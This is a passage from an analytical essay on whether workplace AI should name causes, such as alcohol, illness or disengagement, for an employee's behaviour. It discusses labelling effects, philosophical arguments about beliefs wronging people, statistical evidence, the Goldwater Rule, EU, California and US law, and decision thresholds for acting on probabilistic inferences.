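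Symptom severity made no significant difference in either experiment. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that symptoms matter more than the label, but Yang and colleagues asked patients, who live with their symptoms every day, while Koren and colleagues' participants had only a short description and a name. A manager who knows an employee only from a dashboard is in much the same position as those participants, so the label may influence him more than it influences her close colleagues.

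These were pilot studies that used a fictional person. The new names may also have seemed milder partly because they were unfamiliar. If so, the advantage could fade as people got used to them.

### Relief at being told

Yang and colleagues cite research in which some people felt relief at learning that they were at risk of psychosis. In another study they cite, learning of this risk reduced feelings such as shame, but it also worsened how people saw themselves and how they expected others to see them.

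PsyPost's *Psychiatrists describe the Rumpelstiltskin effect* reports a proposal that a diagnosis can help patients even before treatment begins. One suggested reason is that the diagnosis gives them a way to understand an experience they could not previously put into words. A new mother who learns she has postpartum depression may stop seeing her difficulties as a personal failure, and her family may respond to her differently.

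A label from software could conceivably come as a relief. A driver who keeps nodding off, for example, might be glad to learn that the pattern looks like a sleep disorder and not a lack of willpower. But he benefits only if the suggestion reaches him and is either correct or leads to a proper examination. If only his employer sees it, his reputation is at risk and he doesn't get the explanation.

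A label can also change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. *The Iatrogenic Power of Labeling Medically Unexplained Symptoms* reviews experiments on "diagnosis threat" in people with mild head injuries. Participants did worse on cognitive tests and reported more symptoms when researchers drew their attention to the label and what it implied. A worker who learns that software has labelled her as impaired might likewise become anxious and speak more hesitantly, and her next recording could then seem to confirm the label.

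### What changes when the label comes from software

The young people in Yang and colleagues' study had sought help, and they or their guardians had consented to take part. Clinicians assessed them in a structured interview, and the researchers referred them for treatment if they were not already receiving it. Maria did not ask for an explanation of her speech, and nobody offers her treatment when a percentage appears on her manager's screen.

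Maria also has less control over who knows. The young people could decide which friends and relatives to tell, and their higher secrecy scores for the label suggest that many were selective. Maria's manager sees the label before she does, and she may never learn of it unless the law or the company's rules require him to tell her. He also influences her pay and her job, whereas a clinician uses the label mainly to treat the patient.

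These differences suggest that an employer's label could do more harm than a clinic's, but they don't show how much more. The gap could be small if managers ignore most of what the software shows them, or if employees think its labels are nonsense.

Direct evidence has to come from people software has labelled. Researchers could adapt Yang and colleagues' matching questions to ask employees separately about the behaviour, such as slurred speech, and about the software's explanation of it. They would also need to include people the software had labelled wrongly, because everyone in the psychosis study had met the criteria for being at risk, so it cannot show what being wrongly labelled is like.

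## When should no cause be named?

An AI system should not name a cause if doing so would expose the person to suspicion and the recipient could respond just as well to the behaviour alone. If Maria slurs her words on a call, her manager can ask whether she is well without the system suggesting alcohol. Some philosophers go further and argue that believing the worst of someone can wrong her even when the evidence supports the belief. Lawmakers have mostly based restrictions on the kind of state inferred. For example, an EU employer may not use AI to infer from Maria's face that she is bored, but this ban does not cover inferring that she is ill.

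### Can a well-supported belief wrong someone?

Few people doubt that a careless or false suspicion can wrong its target. Basu (2018), in *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, takes the harder case of a "supposedly rational racist", who might expect a customer to tip badly because of the customer's race. Past injustice has shaped the world, so the evidence may favour such a belief, and the customer may in fact tip badly. Basu argues that the belief can wrong the customer anyway. Applied to Maria, the argument has four steps:

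1. People care what others believe about them, as well as how others treat them.
2. One person can therefore wrong another by what he believes, even if he never acts on it.
3. Good evidence for a belief doesn't always prevent this wrong.
4. So the manager may wrong Maria by believing that she was drunk, even if reliable software gives alcohol a probability of 80%.

The move from step 1 to step 2 is the weakest. People also care whether a rival gets promoted, but the promotion doesn't wrong them, so the argument must explain why Maria has any claim on her manager's beliefs. Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, tries to ground this claim in the role beliefs play in relationships. A colleague who privately thinks of Maria as a drunk already has a different relationship with her, however politely he behaves. This is persuasive for friends and close colleagues, but less so for a manager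 she has met twice.

Basu calls this doctrine doxastic wronging and distinguishes it from moral encroachment, the claim that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified. In the version in *Radical moral encroachment* (Basu, 2019), a belief can require more evidence when the moral stakes are higher. Wrongly concluding that Maria has a bad microphone does her little harm, but wrongly concluding that she was drunk could get her fired. A probability of 80% might therefore justify concluding that her microphone is bad but not that she was drunk.

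Hirvelä, another philosopher, classes Basu's view as radical and the views of Sarah Moss and Renee Bolinger as moderate. On the moderate view, the stakes depend on what the believer might do. A manager who will only offer Maria the afternoon off needs less evidence than one who is deciding whether to report her. On the radical view, the belief itself can raise the stakes, even if the manager does nothing.

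Moss and Bolinger both offer advice that can be applied to software that reports percentages. Bolinger distinguishes giving a claim a high probability from accepting it, which means taking it for granted when deciding what to do. Moss suggests that people should often remember that an individual may be an exception to a statistical generalisation. So Maria's manager could agree that alcohol is 80% likely to be the cause and still refuse to treat her as drunk.

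Some philosophers also apply moral encroachment to degrees of belief, which would cause problems for a developer. If 80% of callers like Maria had been drinking, and the software reported 60% out of consideration for her, its figures would no longer be calibrated, and a sober caller with a better case would lose the benefit of an accurate low figure. It is safer to use the stakes to decide who sees a probability and what they may do with it than to adjust the probability itself.

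### The reply that only evidence counts

Critics of the moral argument say the fault it describes as moral is really bad reasoning. In the podcast episode *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (Journal Entries, 2020), Gardiner, a philosopher, defends the view that people should simply follow the evidence. She argues that racist beliefs are irrational because the evidence doesn't support them or because the believer has made a mistake with statistics.

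Gardiner's diagnosis fits Maria's original list. A manager who sees "alcohol, 19%" and concludes that Maria was drunk has made an error that can be explained without moral theory, as has one who trusts the 55% that results from leaving most causes off the list. But if the figure is 80%, the list is complete and the software is well calibrated, there is no such error to correct. Gardiner could then say only that the manager should be 80% confident, and that what he does next is a separate question.

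*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* argues that beliefs can't wrong people, although it grants that they seem to. In one of its examples, a guest at a smart party assumes from the only non-white guest's race that she works for the caterer, and asks her for a drink. She is offended less by the request than by the belief behind it. If the paper is right, a manager's private suspicion doesn't wrong Maria, although voicing it in a meeting or writing it in her file still could.

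For software, most of this dispute can stay unresolved. A label reaches a manager's screen because a developer put "alcohol" on the list, an employer bought the product and someone decided to run it on Maria's call. These are all actions, whereas a suspicion may form in the manager's mind without anyone choosing it. So even a philosopher who thinks only actions can wrong people can ask whether showing the label wrongs Maria. The dispute matters more for the manager, who has to decide what to think once he has seen the label.

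### When the evidence is about other people

Courts have a related difficulty when the only evidence is statistical. In an example by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organiser sues one spectator, chosen at random, and has no other evidence. There is a 50.1% chance that this spectator didn't pay, which seems to meet the civil standard of "more likely than not". By the same reasoning, the organiser could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

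Most people think he should lose, and courts have sometimes agreed. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case, a bus forced a driver into a parked car at night. She couldn't identify the bus, but the defendant was the only company licensed to run buses on that street. The court held that this was not enough evidence to find the company liable.

Maria's list mixes the two kinds of evidence, since her slurred speech is evidence about her and the base rate comes from other people. Suppose the employer learns that the speaker has been drinking in 2.5% of calls after a Friday lunch, rather than the 0.5% assumed for calls in general. If Maria's call was on a Friday afternoon and the other inputs stay the same, alcohol's share rises from 19% to 54%. The recording is the same, but other people's behaviour has made it more likely than not that she had been drinking.

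Philosophers have offered several accounts of what such evidence lacks. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence against an individual should be causally connected to the fact it is meant to prove. If Maria did drink, the wine may have caused the slurring, but it didn't cause the Friday figure. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that good evidence is sensitive to the truth, meaning that it would probably have been different if the claim were false. A breath test is sensitive because it would almost certainly have been negative if Maria had been sober, whereas the Friday figure would have been the same. Her slurring falls in between, because a dental injection would have caused it too.

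The best objection is that all evidence is ultimately statistical. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that people trust an eyewitness or a breath test because such evidence is usually right, which is itself a claim about frequency. He is right that a 54% probability means the same whether it comes from base rates or a shaky witness. But Enoch and his colleagues also give a practical reason to treat the two kinds of evidence differently. If an employer disciplines people based on Friday figures, staying sober at lunch doesn't protect Maria, so the policy gives her no reason to do it.

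The law isn't consistent here, because courts that accept a doubled risk as proof that a drug caused someone's illness are also relying on group figures. One defence is that many of those cases have no better evidence, since no test can show which of two causes produced a particular cancer. Maria's employer can't use that defence while she can still take a breath test or explain herself.

People often express the same worry by demanding to be treated as individuals. Meeting that demand by banning group statistics would hurt Maria. If the software ignored base rates and treated the five entries on her list as equally common, alcohol's share would rise from 19% to 66%.

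Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen interprets the demand more usefully, as a demand to use the relevant information about a person that is reasonably available. A manager who acts on the list without asking about the dentist does not meet this demand, even if the list is calibrated. Benjamin Eidelson adds that respect requires taking account of how people have shaped their own lives. If Maria gave up drinking ten years ago, software that infers her habits from those of her age group leaves out the fact that matters most to her.

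### The Goldwater Rule

Since 1973, psychiatrists have had a rule against naming a cause for the behaviour of someone they have not examined. The rule stems from the 1964 US presidential election, when *Fact* magazine asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not. Some offered diagnoses such as paranoia, although they had never examined him. Goldwater later sued for libel and won $75,000 in punitive damages.

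The survey also shows how selection can create an apparent consensus. Almost half of the psychiatrists who replied thought Goldwater unfit, but they were fewer than one in ten of those the magazine had asked. Psychiatrists with strong opinions about him had more reason to answer.

The American Psychiatric Association's rule allows members to share their general knowledge of psychiatry with the public, but forbids them to give a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined that person and have permission to speak. Its defenders say that a diagnosis from television clips may be wrong and that the person hasn't agreed to it. They also say that careless diagnoses damage trust in psychiatry, and that using them as insults may discourage people with the same conditions from seeking help. In 2017 the association's ethics committee clarified that the rule covers opinions about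 a public figure's behaviour and speech as well as formal diagnoses.

Critics dispute the assumption that an examination is always the best evidence. Scott Lilienfeld and two other psychologists argued in 2018 that interviews are often a poor guide to personality, and that years of public behaviour and the accounts of people who know someone can be more informative. Psychiatrists already give some opinions without an interview, for example when a court asks them to review a dead person's records, and intelligence agencies commission psychological profiles of foreign leaders.

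Other critics appeal to the public interest, because a president can start a war and voters can't make him have a psychiatric examination. In *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump*, a 2017 book edited by the psychiatrist Bandy Lee, 27 psychiatrists and other mental health experts argued that they had a duty to warn the public. This is a strong argument for letting experts describe dangerous behaviour, but a weaker one for naming a disorder. Voters can judge without a diagnosis whether a leader is impulsive or forgets what he said yesterday, and many people with a diagnosis do demanding jobs well.

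The rule binds only the association's members, but its structure also suits chatbots. If a user asks whether a senator who slurred in an interview was drunk, a chatbot can report what the senator did and what her office said, and explain that tiredness, medicines, strokes and alcohol can all slur speech. It hasn't examined her or obtained her permission, so it has no basis for choosing one of these causes. Such an answer would still serve the public's interest in her fitness for office. That interest couldn't justify a guess about Maria, who holds no office.

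### Which labels the law restricts

Four laws sort three of Maria's possible labels in different ways. "Inside" means that the law restricts the inference, though exceptions may allow it.

| Law | "Drunk" | "Ill" | "Disengaged" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | Probably outside | Outside, except for burnout and depression | Inside, if software infers it from face, voice, posture or typing |
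| California's AB 1883 | Outside | Outside, unless the label describes an emotional state | Inside if it means boredom or resentment; otherwise unclear |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 9 | Probably inside | Inside | Outside, unless it reveals something about health |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Alcohol tests are inside | Inside | Outside, unless the employer sees an impairment behind it |

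### Europe's ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The article doesn't mention biometric data, but the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from such data, to match the Act's definition of emotion recognition.

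Biometric data include a person's face, voice, posture and way of typing, but not the meaning of what they write. An employer would therefore break the ban if its software inferred resentment from Maria's voice, but not if it inferred resentment from her emails. A manager who pastes a transcript into a chatbot also seems not to break the ban.

The European Commission interprets "emotions" broadly. Its examples of banned uses include inferring pupils' interest and attention, measuring employees' boredom or motivation, and monitoring the emotional tone of a team's video calls. The label "disengaged" on Maria's list is similar. The Commission also extends the ban to job applicants. A call centre may use voice recognition to track anger in its customers but not in its employees.

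The ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a lorry can carry a drowsiness alarm. The Commission says that identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition either, but elsewhere it treats software for detecting burnout or depression at work as prohibited. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since depression is an illness. Perhaps the Commission assumes that such software works by inferring low mood. The Commission doesn't mention drunkenness, which seems closer to fatigue than to anger.

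In the exception, "safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to prevent theft. General monitoring of stress doesn't qualify either. An employer might be allowed to detect a lack of concentration in someone who operates dangerous machinery, but only if no less intrusive method would work and the employer doesn't reuse the data to judge the operator's performance. Maria's video call poses no danger to life or health.

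These readings are not final. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). A system that falls outside the ban may still break other laws, such as the GDPR, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

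The ban makes sense given how weak the evidence for emotion recognition is, but it probably leaves alone a more damaging label, "drunk".

### California's AB 1883

California's governor signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's "emotional state" (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). It also forbids them to collect neural data, which are measurements of nervous system activity. It covers public employers but exempts some work on aircraft and defence under federal rules.

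California's law is broader than the EU's in one respect. It is not limited to predicting emotions from biometric data, although ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it that way. The statute defines a surveillance tool as almost any system that collects employees' data or communications by means other than a person's direct observation. Software that infers from Maria's emails that she is resentful could therefore be unlawful in California but lawful under the EU ban.

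The law doesn't define "emotional state". Boredom surely counts, but an employer might argue that "disengaged" describes only how much work Maria does.

Earlier versions went much further and would have stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer a worker's disability status or to draw conclusions from the way a worker walks, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show. Either rule might have covered an alcohol detector that wrongly reads multiple sclerosis as drunkenness. In April the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) called the targeted practices invasive and "scientifically questionable". Cities and counties feared that a broad ban on inferences would catch ordinary cameras, key fobs and GPS trackers. The final law addresses much of that objection but does not mention illness or drink.

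Its safety clause is ambiguous. It lets employers use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could permit safety tools that infer emotions, or only those that don't. The committee's summary of the April version supports the narrower reading, since that version allowed safety tools only if they made no such inferences. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) also reads the final text narrowly, but a court could disagree.

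An employer can be fined up to $500 for each violation. Barnes & Thornburg note that the total depends on how officials count violations. If a company analysed 20 calls by each of 200 employees, the maximum fine would be $100,000 if each employee counted as one violation and $2 million if each call did. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Senators removed workers' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, although the final text still mentions penalties that an employee may recover. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that on the same day the governor signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

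### Guesses about health under the GDPR

Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, some duties under employment law, or occupational medicine. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse.

Rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make it difficult for a developer to argue that "illness or medication, 28%" is a guess and not health data. In 2022 the court held that Article 9 covers information that reveals something sensitive indirectly, such as a spouse's name that discloses a person's sexual orientation. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024 it treated customers' orders for medicines from a pharmacy selling through Amazon as health data, even though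 it was only probable that the medicines were for the customers themselves.

None of these cases involved software that infers illness from a voice, and a court might think that an inference made with 28% confidence reveals nothing. But an employer that pays for such software wants to learn about its employees' health, so it would be odd if low confidence took the result outside the law and the least accurate products therefore faced the lightest rules.

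Article 9 probably covers "drunk" too, since the word describes the state of someone's body. The Dutch data protection authority treats the results of workplace alcohol tests as health data. "Disengaged" normally isn't covered, but an employer that attributes Maria's disengagement to depression has inferred something about her health.

### Medical inquiries and perceived disabilities in the US

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer with at least 15 workers may not require a current employee to have a medical examination, or ask whether she has a disability, unless the examination or question is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law at work, advised in guidance issued in 2000 that the employer generally needs objective evidence that a medical condition is impairing her work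 or making her dangerous.

Under the same guidance, a manager may ask an employee who looks ill whether she is feeling all right, and even whether she has been drinking, but a breath test for alcohol counts as a medical examination. Software that analyses Maria's voice for signs of alcohol or a neurological illness seems more like the breath test than the manager's question. It is used to get information about her body, and it may run on every call, before anyone has a reason to suspect anything. Software that only counts how many calls she answers measures her performance and would not normally be a medical examination.

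The Act also protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled. If the software suggests that Maria has a neurological illness and her manager passes her over for promotion for that reason, she may have a claim even if she is healthy. She doesn't have to show that he thought the illness was severe. The protection doesn't cover impairments that are both minor and expected to last six months or less, so a suspected cold wouldn't count.

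The law protects an employee less when the suggested cause is drunkenness. Alcoholism can be a disability, but employers may ban drinking at work and hold an employee with alcoholism to the same standards as everyone else. A manager who thinks that Maria had too much wine at lunch doesn't necessarily regard her as disabled. Disengagement is not itself an impairment, though he might take it as a sign of one.

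### The case for naming a cause

Refusing to infer causes can also delay help. A manager who is told only that Maria's speech is "unusual" may wait until the meeting ends, even if she is having a stroke. A driver with a sleep disorder may never see a doctor. These are good reasons to infer a cause, but the employer doesn't need to see the inference. The software could show Maria a warning that sudden slurring can be a sign of a stroke, or prompt whoever is with her to call an ambulance.

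The argument from excuse is harder to answer. People explain each other's behaviour with or without software, and a manager who hears slurred speech may think of drink first. From Maria's list, he would learn that alcohol is unlikely and that illness or bad audio are other possible causes. If the list were banned, he would be left with his original guess about her.

But the same list can create suspicion in a manager who had none, so its value to Maria depends on whether anyone already suspects her. One solution is for the software to show no causes by default, but to let Maria request an analysis of the call to defend herself if someone accuses her of drinking. Horiuchi's tiers of duties for such inferences offer a more general way to vary the rules according to how an inference is used.

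If the software named only innocent causes, such as a poor connection or illness, it would stop protecting speakers once managers noticed the pattern. They would take a blank screen to mean that alcohol was the most likely cause. The message can protect speakers only if it is the same for every slurred call, whatever the probabilities: the speaker sounds different from usual, so check the line and ask whether she is well.

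## How strong must the evidence be before anyone acts on an explanation?

The evidence is strong enough when acting on the explanation has a lower expected harm than not acting. So a 19% chance that Maria had been drinking can justify asking her not to drive, but not disciplining her. Many responses don't require knowing the cause of the behaviour.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an explanation is true. *C*<sub>wrong</sub> is the cost of acting when it is false, and *C*<sub>missed</sub> is the cost of failing to act when it is true. If correct choices cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>wrong</sub> and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>missed</sub>. Acting is the better choice when

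*p* > *C*<sub>wrong</sub> ÷ (*C*<sub>wrong</sub> + *C*<sub>missed</sub>)

Suppose Maria is due to drive to a client after her call. Her manager could ask her to postpone the drive or discipline her for drinking at work. The values for harm used here are invented, and only their ratio matters.

| Action | Cost if she is sober | Cost of not acting if she had been drinking | Threshold | Expected cost of acting at 19% | Expected cost of not acting at 19% |
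|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postponing the drive | 1 | 50 | 2% | 0.81 | 9.5 |
| Disciplining her | 10 | 1 | 91% | 8.1 | 0.19 |

Only 0.5% of all callers had been drinking, which is below the 2% threshold, so the manager has no reason to stop everyone from driving or to delay a colleague who sounds normal.

Doctors have used this kind of reasoning since the 1970s. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

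The same formula can set a standard of proof in court. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, argues that a wrongful conviction should count as worse the more severe the punishment is. On his illustrative scale, a judge would need to be 91% sure to convict someone of murder if the sentence would be 30 years in prison, but only 57% sure for shoplifting if it would be four years and a fine. By the same logic, an employer needs stronger evidence to dismiss Maria than to give her a warning. Günther leaves open how to measure severity.

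Correct choices can also have benefits. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of the formula, in which each cost is how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one. If disciplining an employee who drinks also got her into treatment, a benefit worth 2, the cost of missing her would rise from 1 to 3 and the threshold would fall from 91% to 77%.

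### Who sets the costs

An employer that counts only its own losses can set a very low threshold. If it puts the loss from wrongly disciplining Maria at 1 and the loss from ignoring a worker who drinks at 5, the threshold is 17%, and her 19% would be enough. But this calculation leaves out the harm to Maria, which is most of the harm of a wrong decision.

Doctors have no agreed way to weigh the harms of a wrong decision either. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to determine a treatment threshold, which varies with the patient's condition and with how doctors and patients weigh the risks. A doctor and a patient usually want the same outcome, but Maria and her employer may not.

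One safeguard is to check whether the decision changes when the possible errors are weighted differently. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, uses seven cost ratios fixed in advance, from 0.1 to 9. For Maria, 19% justifies an action only if missing a real case is more than 4.3 times as bad as acting wrongly. Most people would probably accept that ratio for drunk driving and reject it for discipline, so they can agree on whether to act without agreeing on an exact ratio.

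*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) points out that requiring a 91% probability of guilt doesn't guarantee ten missed cases for every wrongful punishment. Suppose calibrated software gives 100 workers a 95% probability of having been drinking and another 900 a 1% probability. An employer that disciplines only the first group will punish about five sober people and miss about nine who had been drinking. If the 900 each had a 50% probability instead, the employer would miss about 450.

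### When the probability is itself uncertain

The formula assumes that *p* is reliable. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a forecast is fully calibrated, the best policy based on that forecast alone is to treat it as correct. If it is only partly calibrated, the paper recommends choosing the policy with the best worst-case result across all the true probabilities consistent with what is known about the forecast's calibration. If nothing is known about its calibration, this means ignoring the forecast.

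They also prove that a weaker property, decision calibration, is enough to make trusting the forecast the best policy in this cautious sense. Roughly, the forecasts only have to be right on average on each side of the threshold, as in the earlier umbrella example.

Miscalibration does no harm unless it changes the decision. In the earlier reliability table, 62% of the people given an 80% probability were really intoxicated. An employer with a 91% threshold would leave them alone either way. With a threshold of 75%, it would wrongly act against them. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that the expected loss for each such person is

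(*C*<sub>wrong</sub> + *C*<sub>missed</sub>) × |true share − threshold|

With costs of 3 and 1, that is 4 × 0.13, or 0.52.

Recalibration can't prevent losses that come from giving different people the same probability. Suppose the employer's threshold for some action is 10%. Because the software gave all 1,000 callers a 20% probability of intoxication, the employer would act on every one of them, including the 100 with a speech disorder, only 2% of whom were intoxicated.

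Very high thresholds are especially hard to apply because few cases lie near them. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested software that either acted automatically or sent an item for review. Recalibration cut one model's average penalty from 0.99 to 0.79 when a wrong action was penalised ten times as heavily as a review, but it raised another model's from 0.83 to 1.01 when a wrong action was penalised 100 times as heavily.

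Sometimes the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Two of the earlier models fitted the same recordings equally well but put the probability that Maria had been drinking at 4% and 19%. Both figures are above the 2% threshold for postponing her drive and below the 91% threshold for disciplining her, so the manager doesn't need to know which model is right for either decision. He would need to know for an action with a threshold of 10%, because that falls between the two figures.

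The manager can also look for more evidence before deciding. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that doctors use. They rule out a disease below the lower one, treat it above the upper one and test in between. Suppose a breath test is never wrong and its burden in time and intrusion is 0.1. With the figures for discipline given above, testing Maria is better than doing nothing if *p* is above 10%, and better than disciplining her straight away if *p* is below 99%. At 19%, the manager should test her before he considers discipline, if the law allows it. If the test's burden were 0.2, he should do nothing.

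Even a probability above the threshold may rest on too little evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes Dale Nance's view that a court should have all the evidence one would expect from a conscientious investigation. Others require a probability that further evidence would not easily change. An employer should at least ask Maria what happened before acting, even though a critic could reply that it is always possible to find more evidence.

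### Acting without naming a cause

If every likely cause calls for the same response, nobody has to decide which one is right before acting. A weaving car should slow down and stop safely whether its driver is drunk, asleep or having a seizure. Maria's manager can ask whether she is well, which is sensible if she is ill, tired or drunk, and harmless if the phone line is bad.

This approach also makes the calculation easier. The manager can add the 19% for alcohol to the 28% for illness or medication, since many of these causes would make driving unsafe. The total of 47% is well above the 2% threshold, even without counting tiredness.

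An employer can test whether a response to someone's behaviour works without knowing what caused the behaviour. Suppose a trial found that drivers had fewer crashes when their employer postponed trips after hearing them slur their speech on a call. That would be good evidence for the policy, but it wouldn't show that the software could identify alcohol as the cause of the slurring. Mukundan and colleagues make the same point about trials of AI-assisted diagnosis, where better patient outcomes don't prove that the software's explanations are right.

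Responding only to behaviour can still be unfair. An employee who always slurs her speech might have her drives postponed every week, and these small burdens accumulate. Comparing her speech that day with her usual speech would prevent most of these delays.

The approach fails when different causes need different treatments. A sugary drink can help someone with low blood sugar, but it could choke someone who has trouble swallowing after a stroke. A doctor also needs to know the type of stroke, because drugs that dissolve a clot can be dangerous if the cause is bleeding in the brain.

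The doctor needs to know the cause of Maria's behaviour, but her manager only needs enough reason to call an ambulance. If missing a stroke is 500 times as bad as a needless call, he has enough reason once the probability of a stroke is above about 0.2%. The danger is that he decides she is drunk and leaves her to sleep it off.

Punishment and prevention also depend on the cause, for Maria as for the drowsy truck driver.

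### The Validity Case

A 2026 proposal by Mukundan and colleagues would require an institution to present a Validity Case before it relies on an AI system's explanation of a person's behaviour. A Validity Case is a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim that affects an important decision. They derive this duty from *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. They argue that an institution can't count a benefit that depends on an inference unless it has evidence for that inference.

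No single accuracy threshold applies to every explanation. The evidence needed before anyone acts on one depends on the claim, the harm an error would do, whether anyone could reverse that harm, and the alternatives. A Validity Case answers seven questions.

| Question | What Maria's employer might have to show |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | Whether 19% is the chance that she had been drinking or the chance that drink made her slur |
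| Do the observations support that meaning? | That the software learned from breath tests and not from managers' guesses |
| What could undermine the inference? | How it allows for illness, medicines and bad connections |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | Test results for similar staff, including people with speech disorders |
| What reliance is justified? | Whether the figure may prompt a question, a breath test or discipline |
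| Who must answer a challenge? | A reviewer who can disregard the figure and correct the decision |
| When must reliance change? | Which changes require new tests, and who can suspend the software |

An assessor then reaches one of four findings. Maria's call could produce all of them, because the software makes several claims about her:

1. "Disengagement" has no clear meaning. The employer must redefine the label or withdraw it.
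2. "Alcohol" has a clear meaning, but the base rate is a guess. The employer must get better evidence, narrow the use or stop relying on the figure. It may not treat the uncertainty as a sign that she was drunk.
3. Good evidence shows that the software can detect unusual speech. The employer may use it to prompt a manager to check the line and ask whether she is well.
4. New breath tests show that most people labelled "probably drunk" were sober. The employer must suspend the label and reconsider past decisions based on it.

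The employer would also have to monitor whom the software flags, when managers override it and whether its mistakes are concentrated in particular groups. Any restriction must appear on the manager's screen and in staff procedures, since few managers will read the technical documentation. If the software has a systematic fault, remedies may include reassessing everyone affected, correcting their records and notifying anyone who received the label.

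Mukundan and colleagues illustrate the process with an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts that they will leave within a year. Managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The assessor would make the employer withdraw that description, even if the forecasts were accurate. The employer would also have to delay automatic rejection, because it has tested the model only on people it hired.

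They acknowledge that nobody has shown that Validity Cases improve decisions. Reviewers would need expertise, independence and access to the evidence, and a completed form proves nothing by itself. Deciding how much evidence is enough also involves value judgements. They add that any human procedure that replaces the software needs the same scrutiny, so Maria's employer couldn't go back to trusting managers' hunches without checking those too.

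### UNESCO's Recommendation and Horiuchi's scheme

The second proposal builds on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025. The Recommendation is non-binding guidance for national policy (UN News, 2025). It mainly concerns devices that interact with the nervous system, but it also covers other data that people can use to infer mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate.

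A brochure by three national commissions for UNESCO summarises its rules for the workplace. Governments should ensure that:

- employers consult workers and decide with them how to use neurotechnology
- each worker actively opts in and can opt out at any time
- employers don't use data that reveal mental states for purposes workers haven't agreed to
- employers don't share such data outside the business without workers' explicit approval

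The brochure recognises that workers may feel pressure to agree, which would make "voluntary" use hard to guarantee.

The Recommendation calls for rules that vary with risk but doesn't specify them. Horiuchi tries to specify them. He imagines an employer that receives a score rating an applicant as emotionally unstable. The score could come from a headset that reads brain signals or from the applicant's old online posts. Some laws specifically protect people against scores based on brain signals, but the applicant could be rejected because of the score in either case.

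His rules therefore apply whatever the source of the data, if three conditions are met: technology produces or shapes a label, score or similar output; someone treats that output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, pays attention or intends to act; and the output can be linked to an identifiable person. Calling the output "engagement" or "risk" doesn't exempt it.

Horiuchi would regulate the input, the attribution and its use separately. Rules on the input, including how the software collects it, would give Maria's employer duties before the software had labelled anyone. Storing or sending the attribution "disengagement, 9%" would create further duties, as would using it, for example in deciding on a promotion. Getting Maria's consent to that use wouldn't excuse secret analysis at the input stage.

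Seven questions then determine how strict the rules are.

| Question | Answer for Maria |
|---|---|
| Do the rules apply? | Yes for "disengagement", probably not for "alcohol" |
| Does a system use the attribution to intervene, without consent or an independent human decision? | No, because her manager decides |
| Is any part of the process hidden from her? | Yes, if nobody has told her about the software |
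| Does the attribution inform a major decision? | Yes, if it affects her job or promotion |
| Would refusing cost her a lot, with no equivalent alternative? | Yes, if she would lose her job |
| Does the situation call for extra safeguards? | Yes, if the software monitors her continuously |
| Could an intervention based on an error do serious harm that is hard to reverse? | Possibly, if it ends her employment |

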